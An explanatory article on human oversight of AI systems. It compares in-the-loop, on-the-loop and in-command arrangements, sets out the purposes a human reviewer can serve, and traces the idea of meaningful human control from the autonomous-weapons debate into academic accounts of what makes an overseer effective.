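# Human oversight roles for advanced AI: who oversees, with what authority, and who answers for it

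## What is human oversight of AI, and where does the person stand?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system, judge what it does and intervene when something goes wrong. Laws, treaty drafts and company policies call for it, mainly because AI systems make mistakes and someone has to answer for them. These documents differ widely on what the person should do, what the person may stop and whom the person reports to.

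An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A chatbot uses a model to answer what a person types, and nothing further happens until the person acts on the answer. An AI agent is a model connected to other software so that it can send an email, change a file or move money, and it can take many such steps towards a goal without asking at each one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act.

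Any such system involves several parties. When an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds, the company that built the agent is the developer (EU law uses the term "provider", which covers whoever develops a system or places it on the market). The shop is the deployer because it uses the agent under its own authority. The employee who gives the agent its work is the user, and the overseer is whoever is assigned to watch the agent and step in. The customer awaiting the refund is the person affected, and may never learn that an agent handled the case.

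One person can hold more than one of these positions. Commercial agents often ask users for permission while they run. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this makes the user an overseer too, while still having the original work to finish.

### Oversight and control

A typical official definition comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and having the ability to intervene. The ability to intervene differs from monitoring and evaluating, because someone can do both without having the power to stop the system.

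Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. They start from research on company boards, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight is watching what others do. Applied to AI, control aims to prevent failures before or during operation, through engineering or day-to-day management. Oversight in their narrow sense happens afterwards, or at the level of policy. It helps people detect and repair failures and gives them a reason to do better next time. Oversight that is meant to prevent harm also needs control. For example, an alarm that flags a strange payment can help prevent it only if someone can then block the payment.

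Most laws and researchers use "human oversight" in a broad sense that includes the power to intervene. This does no harm as long as everyone knows which powers a given overseer has. Suppose the shop tells its customers that a person oversees every refund, but that person only reads a log the next morning. The shop can honestly promise to find and correct errors, but not to prevent them. That may be tolerable for refunds, since a mistaken one may still be reversible, just as banks sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer they caught late. But if the agent emailed a customer's medical records to a stranger, the shop couldn't undo the disclosure.

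Some promises of human oversight fail for other reasons. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise and so can be controlled only through limits that engineers set beforehand. They also mention AI-written changes to complex software, whose effects even the software's developers often can't foresee. A person watching those changes in real time provides little oversight. In their view, a company that claims oversight should state which risk the oversight addresses and how it could fail, and an outsider should be able to check the claim.

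The reverse problem occurs when people can see what is wrong but have no authority to fix it. This happened in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

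### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three names for the overseer's position are in wide use. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines recommend all three positions and treat them as different degrees of oversight, as the law firm Kramer Levin notes in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves or decides. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the person falls asleep, the system stops in the first arrangement and keeps running in the second.

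Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, which older scales of automation hide. On one well-known scale, a computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and a computer at level six gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. A person who does nothing therefore blocks the action at level five but allows it at level six, yet the scale presents the change as one more small step towards autonomy.

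A human in command decides whether, where and within what limits a system may operate, but doesn't review each act. Baum and colleagues give the fullest recent account of something close to this, which they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes down rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back, then afterwards reads the logs and revises the rules for the next round. Their example is an agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group and handles dozens of items an hour. She would be back to doing her own mail if she approved every reply, but if she only looked at overall patterns she would miss the breaches that matter to her, such as a careless line to a journalist about unpublished work. Revising the rules is essential because, for Baum and Laux, a limit that nobody can revisit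 while the system is in service is just a design choice.

Researchers disagree about whether someone whose approval an AI system needs to proceed counts as an overseer. Baum and Laux say no, because approval is part of the process and an overseer stands outside it, though one person may do both jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists approval checkpoints as a form of human oversight, along with on-the-loop monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted review. The disagreement is partly about words, but Baum and Laux's practical point is that a person can fill the approval role perfectly without overseeing anything, for example by clicking "approve" four hundred times without thinking.

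Practice is moving away from having a person approve each action. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. The *Singapore Consensus* states that as AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, people cannot approve each one.

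### Before release, during operation, after the fact

Oversight also differs in when it happens. Before release, people can audit a system or attack it to find its faults (red-teaming). This catches a lot, but Mitchell and colleagues explain that it can't be enough for agents, because no tester can list everything an agent might do when it is built to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions.

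The EDPS considers operation the stage where oversight can matter most, because an overseer can still act before an output takes effect. A review belongs to this stage if it happens before that point, even if hours have passed since the system produced the output. If the shop holds all refunds until someone has checked the day's batch at six o'clock, that person can still stop a payment.

Oversight after the fact covers log reviews, appeals and accident reports. It comes too late for the case under review, but it can improve later ones if the findings reach someone who can change the system. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback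 on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, so it went into the system only once. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even with a better interface. Eight tutors at one university don't represent overseers in general, but overseers anywhere could find faults that never get fixed.

### Four hundred refunds a day

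Suppose the shop's agent proposes 400 refunds a day, and a careful check takes two minutes.

When a person is in the loop, they approve each refund before the money leaves, so they can stop any bad one. At two minutes per refund, this takes 13 hours and 20 minutes a day, which is full-time work for nearly two reviewers. If the shop gives the job to one person with an eight-hour day, that person has only 72 seconds per refund. The likely result is what Mitchell and colleagues describe as approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even careful reviewers see only one case at a time, so they may approve twenty plausible claims from the same fraudster under twenty names. They also never see the customers whom the agent wrongly turned down, because they review only the refunds it proposes.

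When a person is on the loop, the refunds go out by default, one every 72 seconds, while the person watches a screen. At two minutes a check, this person could examine at most 240 of the 400, and in practice will look at the ones that seem unusual. The arrangement suits failures that are sudden and visible. If the agent starts paying the same customer repeatedly, the overseer can halt it, but after a ten-minute delay about eight payments will have gone out. Wrong refunds that look ordinary will mostly get through. With faster agents, watching becomes unrealistic. Johann Laux, a co-author of the gate-and-switch account, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that nobody can oversee agents meaningfully at their pace without AI tools of their own.

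A manager in command of a refund agent sets a spending limit, say €50 per refund. At 400 refunds a day, the agent could still lose €20,000, so the manager adds a daily ceiling of €8,000. This takes a few minutes and bounds the damage even when nobody is watching, provided the payment system enforces the ceiling. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't enough, because the agent may fail to follow it. The limits also don't ensure that the agent makes the right refunds. It could waste €7,900 every day within the rules, or refuse every honest customer and spend nothing.

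A sensible shop would mix these. If 20 of the 400 refunds exceed €50 and go to a person, approval takes 40 minutes, and the ceiling covers the rest. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends a similar approach, matching the intervention to the risk and reversibility of the action and relaxing approval only as the agent proves reliable. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower risks, but calls for the oversight to be clearly defined and properly documented in every case.

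### What an oversight post consists of

Human oversight works only if someone has the job of overseeing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for describing that job, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. One of its worked cases is air traffic control, where AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict each aircraft's path, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. The template describes the people who oversee these tools under four headings.

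The overseers are front-line air traffic controllers, each with a sector of airspace, and their supervisors. Controllers know traffic patterns, aircraft performance, local airspace and weather, while supervisors know how the systems behave across many sectors and how to shift staff between them. Both have the authority to override or ignore a recommendation immediately, and to disable a malfunctioning tool or call in the technical team. Controllers are responsible for acting on any situation that could cause an incident in their sector or at its edge, and supervisors must spot conflicts between sectors and keep the workload even.

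The template is useful because it shows gaps as empty or overlapping boxes. For Ofqual's advisory group, the authority box would have been empty. In a hiring case, the template revealed two official overseers, each of whom could assume the other was dealing with a problem. Gaube and colleagues identify a similar risk between controller and supervisor.

The air-traffic case also shows that the authority to stop a system requires a fallback, because aircraft can't pause in mid-air while someone investigates. Controllers can switch off a faulty tool because they can return to manual procedures, and many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. Away from the control room, engineers and experienced controllers study the logged errors, and compliance officers can suspend a system altogether. The framework's co-authors wrote this example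 to try out their template. It describes what the role should look like and doesn't measure how many AI errors controllers catch.

### Domain experts and specialists in AI failure

According to *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025), a competent overseer may be either a domain expert, such as a doctor or a judge, who can tell whether a particular output is right, or someone who is trained in how AI systems fail but couldn't do the underlying task.

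A domain expert's natural method is to redo the AI's work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which people with a background in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked at borderline cases, or worked out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and used them to decide where to look. A failure specialist uses that last approach, and the participants asked for more insight into the system so that they could use it too.

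The specialist has the opposite weakness. In the hiring case of Gaube and colleagues, an AI system transcribes video interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio causes transcription errors, more of them when English isn't the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who sees a low score may conclude that the applicant is weak. A technician who tracks error rates across groups can see the pattern but doesn't know whether this applicant would be good at the job. The framework gives each of them a role and requires them to report to each other. For the longer-term review of air-traffic tools, it suggests using controllers with technical training, who would have both kinds of knowledge.

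## What is the person there to do?

An organisation can put a person in the loop, on the loop or in command for many reasons. A hospital may have a nurse approve an AI system's decisions to catch mistakes, to give patients a person to deal with, or to have someone sign for the decisions. These purposes call for different powers, skills and working conditions, so a hospital that never chose between them probably hasn't given the nurse what she needs for any of them.

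*Humans in the Loop*, by three American law professors (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), gives the fullest list of purposes. They use "human in the loop" broadly, for anyone involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make, including someone who only watches but can intervene. They cite a count of more than forty government policies in the United States that require such involvement. Yet policymakers rarely state what they want the person to achieve, and without that nobody can tell whether the person is achieving it.

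### Nine roles

The most familiar role is corrective, where the person improves the system's results. One form is error correction, where the person catches results that are factually wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency let its MIDAS system accuse people of fraud without this check. The system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't read, and the agency then began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were still wrong. The reviewers may have helped, or they may have had easier cases, but they missed many errors.

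Corrective work also includes adjusting a result that suits most people but not the person it is applied to. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is possible, so a doctor has to notice when a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The person may also be there to correct bias. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black women than with white men, which may be why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado wanted people to verify its matches.

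A person in a resilience role is there to act when the system breaks down, like a pilot who takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive. They may have nothing to do for months but must stay ready.

Two roles concern what an organisation owes to the people it decides about. In the first, the justificatory role, a person gives reasons for the decision so that, for example, a prisoner refused parole can accept or contest the refusal. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people found legal decisions less legitimate the more AI contributed to them, although the origin of the data mattered far more. The person giving reasons may invent a plausible one afterwards without knowing how the system reached its result.

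A dignitary role rests on the idea that it is degrading for a machine to settle something important about someone's life. On the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. On the weaker version, the decision-maker shows respect by doing something useful, such as listening to an objection. This role matters a great deal in criminal sentencing and hardly at all when an automated defence system shoots down missiles.

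In an accountability role, someone answers for the result, as a doctor answers for a diagnosis after considering the software's suggestion. Crootof and colleagues consider this legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A person who lacks these just takes the blame.

A stand-in is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. An official who initials every benefits decision without opening the file would be an example. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins. The Social Science Research Council quotes Nicolas Spatola, who in 2026 called the human in the loop "procedural theater".

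The warm-body role exists to save the person's job. A rule that kept drivers in self-driving lorries would protect their livelihoods, even if it led to more accidents and more expensive freight. The role therefore puts the worker's interests ahead of those of the people the system affects.

Friction roles rely on people being slow. A regulator worried about high-speed share trading could require a person to approve each trade. Websites do something similar when they make visitors pick out pictures of pipes to prove they aren't robots.

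Finally, a person in an interface role helps others use the system. A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software, suggests options and explains the result in plain language. The adviser may have no influence on the result, so Crootof and colleagues treat this as a borderline case of being in the loop. A trained expert who interpreted AI for other people and could also limit what it did would combine the interface role with a corrective one.

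The list isn't exhaustive, and one person often has several roles. It is useful mainly because the roles require different things. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame doesn't need any power.

### One nurse in a busy emergency department

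Suppose an emergency department uses AI to sort arriving patients into five levels of urgency, and a nurse must confirm each level before the patient joins the queue. Confirming takes three minutes, so she can handle 20 patients an hour. One evening, 24 arrive every hour. After four hours, 16 people, one of whom may be having a heart attack, are waiting just for her to confirm the levels the software has assigned. The last of them will wait 48 minutes.

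The nurse adds delay, which can be valuable in share trading but is a harm in itself here. The delay would be worthwhile if she caught enough mistakes. But if she sees only the software's verdict and the vital signs it used, she has little basis for correcting it and may agree with all 20 patients' levels every hour, which would add delay without correcting any mistakes.

Her other roles can also conflict. If she spends six minutes with each patient, she can treat people with more respect and may hear about a symptom that never reached the software, but she sees only ten patients an hour. If the hospital holds her responsible for anyone who deteriorates in the waiting room, she has reason to move every doubtful case up a level, until the urgent queue fills with people who could have waited. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar conflict for American doctors. Many states require them to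 consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company that produces the score insists that it doesn't replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing.

The hospital may also have promised its staff that AI won't cost any jobs. If it defends the nurse's post purely as a safety measure, it hides that promise and makes alternatives harder to consider. Better software might prevent more errors than the nurse does, and the hospital could then discuss openly whether keeping her job is worth the longer wait. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state the person's intended role, or at least to require the system's designers and users to state it. They suggest lighter scrutiny for organisations that define the role well and fines for those that refuse to define it.

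Once the hospital decides that correction matters most, it could let the software's level take effect immediately. Meanwhile, the nurse would talk to the patients sent to wait, since a mistake about them is the most dangerous kind. She would then be on the loop instead of in it, and probably more useful.

A human check delayed the response to the Notre-Dame fire in April 2019, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs from press reports. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, because a person is supposed to weed out false alarms first. At the cathedral, the alarm sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working unsupervised. He phoned a guard, who had to climb for six minutes to check the attic and went up the wrong building. The employee then tried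 to reach his manager. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection. Checking for false alarms was sensible, but nobody had prepared the people involved to do it quickly.

### Dividing up the tasks

Many policymakers favor a human in the loop because people and machines seem to have complementary strengths. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans do well and what machines do well in air traffic control. Machines were better at repetitive work and humans at improvising. Engineers still call such lists MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

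Crootof and colleagues accept that the lists contain some truth, but they object to assigning each task to whichever side is better at it and expecting to get the best of both. Combining people and machines creates work that appeared in neither column. Somebody has to watch the machine for long periods, which people do badly, and take over from it at short notice, which is hard for anyone.

A self-driving car, for example, follows the curves of a motorway well but may not recognise debris on the road. People may be better than software at dealing with strange objects, so the list implies that the car should hand over to the driver when debris appears. But by then the driver may be looking elsewhere and have no time to react. US road-safety investigators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

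Even a person's good judgement can cause harm in a badly designed system. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* had learned to distrust its faulty new navigation system, so he ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this switched off several safeguards and let steering control move between stations without the crew noticing. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died.

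People and machines can still work well together. For a time, at least, teams of humans and chess programs beat both humans and programs playing alone. Crootof and colleagues argue that such success requires design, and that regulators should therefore set rules for the whole human-machine system, covering the equipment, training, workload and surrounding organisation.

Their most detailed example is the American rules for train control. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and have the system explain its automatic actions. They must group similar controls together and use no more than seven colours on a display. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with actual performance in service.

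Nuclear regulators learned a similar lesson from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The staff uncovered the reactor core by mistake, but their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now has 563 pages of guidelines on control-room displays, alarms and workstations. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration gives more general advice and has some manufacturers test their devices with the people who will use them, since a device may be used in a dark room or a moving vehicle.

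Such rules are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues chose examples where failure can kill and the goals are easy to check. A regulator can count train crashes, but it is much less clear how to measure whether a human reviewer has protected someone's dignity. Their case for regulating whole systems is therefore strongest for corrective and resilience roles. In the emergency department, regulating the whole system would mean testing the nurse and the software together before use, limiting how many patients she must check in an hour, and recording how often she overrides the software and whether she was right.

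### How much the person's answer can change

In any role, the person may have a large or small influence on the outcome, and Chiodo and colleagues propose a precise way to describe that influence. They borrow from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a machine can work out by following fixed rules. Mathematicians in this field sometimes imagine a machine that passes questions it can't answer to a helper called an oracle. Chiodo and colleagues treat the human as the oracle. They assume only that the developers couldn't program the human's answers in advance, not that the human is right or even consistent.

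They then distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as their example:

- In trivial monitoring, the person can stop the machine but can't otherwise change what it produces. The planner offers one route, and the driver takes it or leaves it.
- In endpoint action, the machine does its work, asks one question that matters and adopts the answer as its result. The planner shows the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and one that passes plenty of fuel stations, and the driver picks.
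- In involved interaction, the machine and the person go back and forth. The driver types that they want to visit a sibling. The planner asks when, then what they need to bring, then who else is coming, and each answer affects what it calculates and asks next. It may end up suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

In mathematical terms, trivial monitoring is a total function whose result doesn't depend on the oracle. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine consults the oracle once and stops. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, in which the machine may consult the oracle any number of times, with no limit fixed in advance.

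A machine can ask questions and ignore the answers, so counting questions isn't enough to tell these apart. Chiodo and colleagues count only "real queries", where different answers leave different sets of possible results. Suppose a machine is trying to work out the sum of two unknown whole numbers. If it asks whether the first is even, the answer rules out nothing, since the sum could still be any whole number. If it then asks whether the second is even, the answer settles whether the sum is odd or even. Whether a question matters therefore depends on the rest of the process. Showing that a person's answers count requires a close analysis of the whole system, which is harder than showing that a person is present.

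The theory also leaves out practical matters. Mathematically, twenty yes-or-no questions differ little from a single list of all 1,048,576 possible combinations of answers, but a driver could manage the questions and could not use the list.

This classification differs from the gate and switch of Baum and Laux. If the planner waits for the driver to accept its one route, the driver is a gate and therefore in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. For Chiodo and colleagues, the same driver is only a trivial monitor, because they can refuse the route but not improve it. Their definition doesn't count stopping the machine as a result. That makes sense for a route, but when a reviewer blocks a refund, the customer does get a result. Anyone who applies the scheme to refunds or loans must first decide whether a refusal counts as an outcome. If it does, a reviewer who can only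 approve or refuse falls under endpoint action.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. Every question reveals something about what the machine is doing at that point, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones, and the person has more chances to spot a problem early. But they say this brings an unavoidable trade-off, because the more an arrangement reveals about how a result came about, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for it.

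Suppose a man collapses in the emergency department after being told to wait. If the nurse chose his urgency level from three that the software offered, the record shows which one she picked but not why the software offered those three. If the software instead asked her a dozen questions as she assessed him, the record shows much more of how the decision was made. But each answer changed what the software did next, and its questions shaped how she saw the patient, so it may be impossible to tell whether an answer she gave or the software's use of it gave him a low priority.

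"Unavoidable" is probably too strong. Software could explain more by displaying its intermediate steps without asking anyone a question, and that wouldn't blur who did what. A clear record of the nurse's choice also doesn't settle whether it is fair to blame her for it, since she may have had only ten seconds to make it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that more interaction isn't always better, because a long series of questions can tire people out and many small exchanges can look like serious involvement while barely affecting the result.

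### Seeming to decide

The person overseeing a system may appear to have more or less influence than they do. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human influences particular decisions from whether a human appears to. The two often match, as when a judge visibly decides a case, or when everyone knows that a lottery involves no human judgement.

"Strange Loops: Apparent Versus Actual Human Involvement in Automated Decision Making" uses the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person seems to make a decision but doesn't. A skeuomorph is a design feature left over from an older technology, such as the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. In the paper's example, a clerk at a motor-vehicle office tells a driver that the insurance card must be on paper. The driver pleads because a person looks open to persuasion, but the clerk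 has no authority to make an exception. The driver has wasted the effort and may never find out who could have helped.

The credit-scoring company SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and passed the score to banks, which officially made the lending decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision, because the banks relied on it so heavily. Chiodo and colleagues interpret this as the bank slipping from endpoint action back to trivial monitoring. They suggest that the software should have put questions to the lender during the calculation, such as whether the applicant's postcode was relevant. That might have helped, but an employee who follows every score could also give every question the same answer.

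Workplaces can produce the same effect without changing anyone's formal authority. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, found three arrangements, in which AI supports a worker's decision, makes a decision that the worker must explain, or directs the work. In some cases of the third kind, the software officially only supported decisions, but the organisation expected its professionals to start from the software's recommendation. This gave the recommendation much of the force of an instruction.

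The opposite mismatch is faux automation, where hidden people do work that seems automatic. An early example is the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Most of the other examples in *Strange Loops* date from 2015 to 2019, when AI could do far less than it can now. Google's Duplex assistant phoned businesses to make bookings in a lifelike voice, but Google admitted that a human started about a quarter of the calls and stepped into about 15 per cent of the rest, so people took part in roughly 36 per cent of all calls. Delivery robots on the Berkeley campus seemed to find their own way, but workers in Colombia, who earned less than two dollars an hour, sent them directions every five to ten seconds.

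Hidden labour makes poor pay and conditions easy to overlook. It also affects privacy, because people may share things with a machine that they wouldn't want a stranger to read. Users of the expenses app Expensify were dismayed to learn that human contractors were transcribing their receipts. Hidden labour also misdirects complaints. If a human moderator wrongly removes a post from a social network and users believe software did it, they will blame automation, and might even oppose an automated system that would have done better.

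Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also see a problem for democracy, since the public can't sensibly debate whether to automate a kind of decision if it doesn't know who or what makes that decision now. But they don't think a human face on an automated process is always wrong. Many people would want a doctor to tell them they are dying, even if software made the prognosis, and a robot that cares for the elderly may be more comforting if it seems human.

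The appearance of a human causes trouble when it leads people to expect a power that isn't there. Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves correct the false appearance, which may be enough for someone booking a haircut. But someone appealing against a refused loan needs a person with the authority to change the decision.

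## What makes human control meaningful?

Human control of an AI system is meaningful when people's reasons shape what the system does and others can fairly hold someone responsible for the results. A clerk who can't make exceptions lacks meaningful control, and so does a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. It is harder to say how much influence and understanding a person needs, and whether they must be present when the system acts.

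### A phrase from the campaign against autonomous weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harmful weapons. In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, compared this promise with a 2011 military doctrine note. According to the note, an unmanned aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensors alone, provided its control system had properly assessed the legal requirements. The two statements are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Even a fully autonomous weapon operates within some limits set by a person, and Article 36 argued that this couldn't be enough.

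The group made three demands. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested and the likely effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. The group required this control over each individual attack, although one attack could include several targets. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

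Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) left the definition of meaningful human control open, asking delegates what such control over individual attacks would consist of and at what point it stops being meaningful. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explained that such an open phrase gave governments a common language whatever their technical knowledge. It also let them focus on an aim they might share, keeping some control over all weapons, without having to predict the technology first. A precise definition might never be necessary, since the law of war already prohibits "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

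But people could agree on the phrase "meaningful human control" and mean very different things by it. UNIDIR found that some took it to require an operator who makes every critical decision, while others thought a reliable and predictable design was enough. Many also dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what people were supposed to control. In the UN weapons talks, "context-appropriate human judgment and control" has since replaced the phrase. The philosopher Nathan Wood suggests in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that some states found the original too political.

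### Tracking and tracing

Engineers need a more precise definition of "meaningful human control" than diplomats do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) therefore set out to turn the phrase into a theory with design requirements. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their actions, which requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia fails the first condition if he sees a reason to go outside and help a stranger but can't act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second because the reasons they respond to are someone else's.

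Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this view.

The first is tracking. A system must respond, in a way people can demonstrate and verify, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. If those reasons changed, the system would behave differently, and if the relevant facts changed, it would detect that too. They take this counterfactual test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. It did well on its photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record therefore doesn't prove tracking, because it may lack the cases that would expose a fault.

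The reasons can belong to designers, lawmakers or others involved, not just the operator, so a self-driving car can be under control when it obeys traffic law against its owner's wishes. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war for military advantage, the weapon is still under the commander's control and the commander is to blame.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

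Tracing can fail even when nobody intends any harm. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one person then has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, which leaves a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not only that someone can be blamed afterwards.

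### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. An overseer is effective if and only if they have four things:

- Causal power means that the overseer can make a sufficient difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them none.
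- Epistemic access means that they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means that they can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions mean that they want to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist who overrides admissions software to mark down applicants of colour may meet every condition except this one.

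Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, hold that a commander with bad intentions can be fully in control. The larger difference is that they assess a whole arrangement of people and machines, while Sterz and colleagues assess one person within it.

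### A loan officer who pays for every override

Suppose a bank's software refuses an applicant whose income looks low because she spent half the year on parental leave. The loan officer notices this and has the authority to override the refusal. But every override requires a written report and reduces his bonus, so he lets the refusal stand.

Sterz and colleagues distinguish an option that only seems to exist from one that is real but unattractive. The officer's override works, so he has causal power. He also knows what is wrong and could choose to act. The penalty mainly affects his intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may hold back when they think they can't justify it well. By the researchers' definitions, the officer is morally responsible but ineffective.

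That seems harsh, since the bank designed the penalty, but on their account the managers can be responsible too. A severe enough threat might also excuse the officer, because Fischer and Ravizza include coercive threats among the things that remove responsibility. Losing a bonus probably isn't severe enough, but losing a job might be, and neither account gives a threshold.

To test for tracking, the bank could compare two applicants who are identical except for the reason their income is low. If the officer refuses both because of the penalty but would otherwise treat them differently, the lending process isn't responding to the applicants' circumstances. It may still respond well to the managers' wish for quick decisions and few defaults. If a manager understands the software and the penalty and accepts responsibility for both, the process also meets the tracing condition. Whether it is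 under meaningful control then depends on whether fairness to applicants counts as a relevant reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition doesn't settle such questions. But if the bank tells applicants that the officer protects them from the software's mistakes, he should meet the four conditions.

Lack of choice also affects how overseers see themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. The study measured how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are. For example, the loan officer might feel blameless because he stopped trying long ago.

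### Eight seconds to approve a strike

An operator who has eight seconds to approve a target takes the positive action that Article 36 asked for, and her superiors can hold her accountable. But she has too little information, or what Sterz and colleagues call "epistemic access." If she had only a fraction of a second, she might also lose what they call "causal power."

Whether a decision is meaningful depends on more than its speed. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. The person can see what matters, and stopping the robot probably does little harm. The strike operator needs to know who is in the building and how many civilians may die, then weigh that harm against the military gain. She can't do this in eight seconds unless somebody has done most of the work beforehand.

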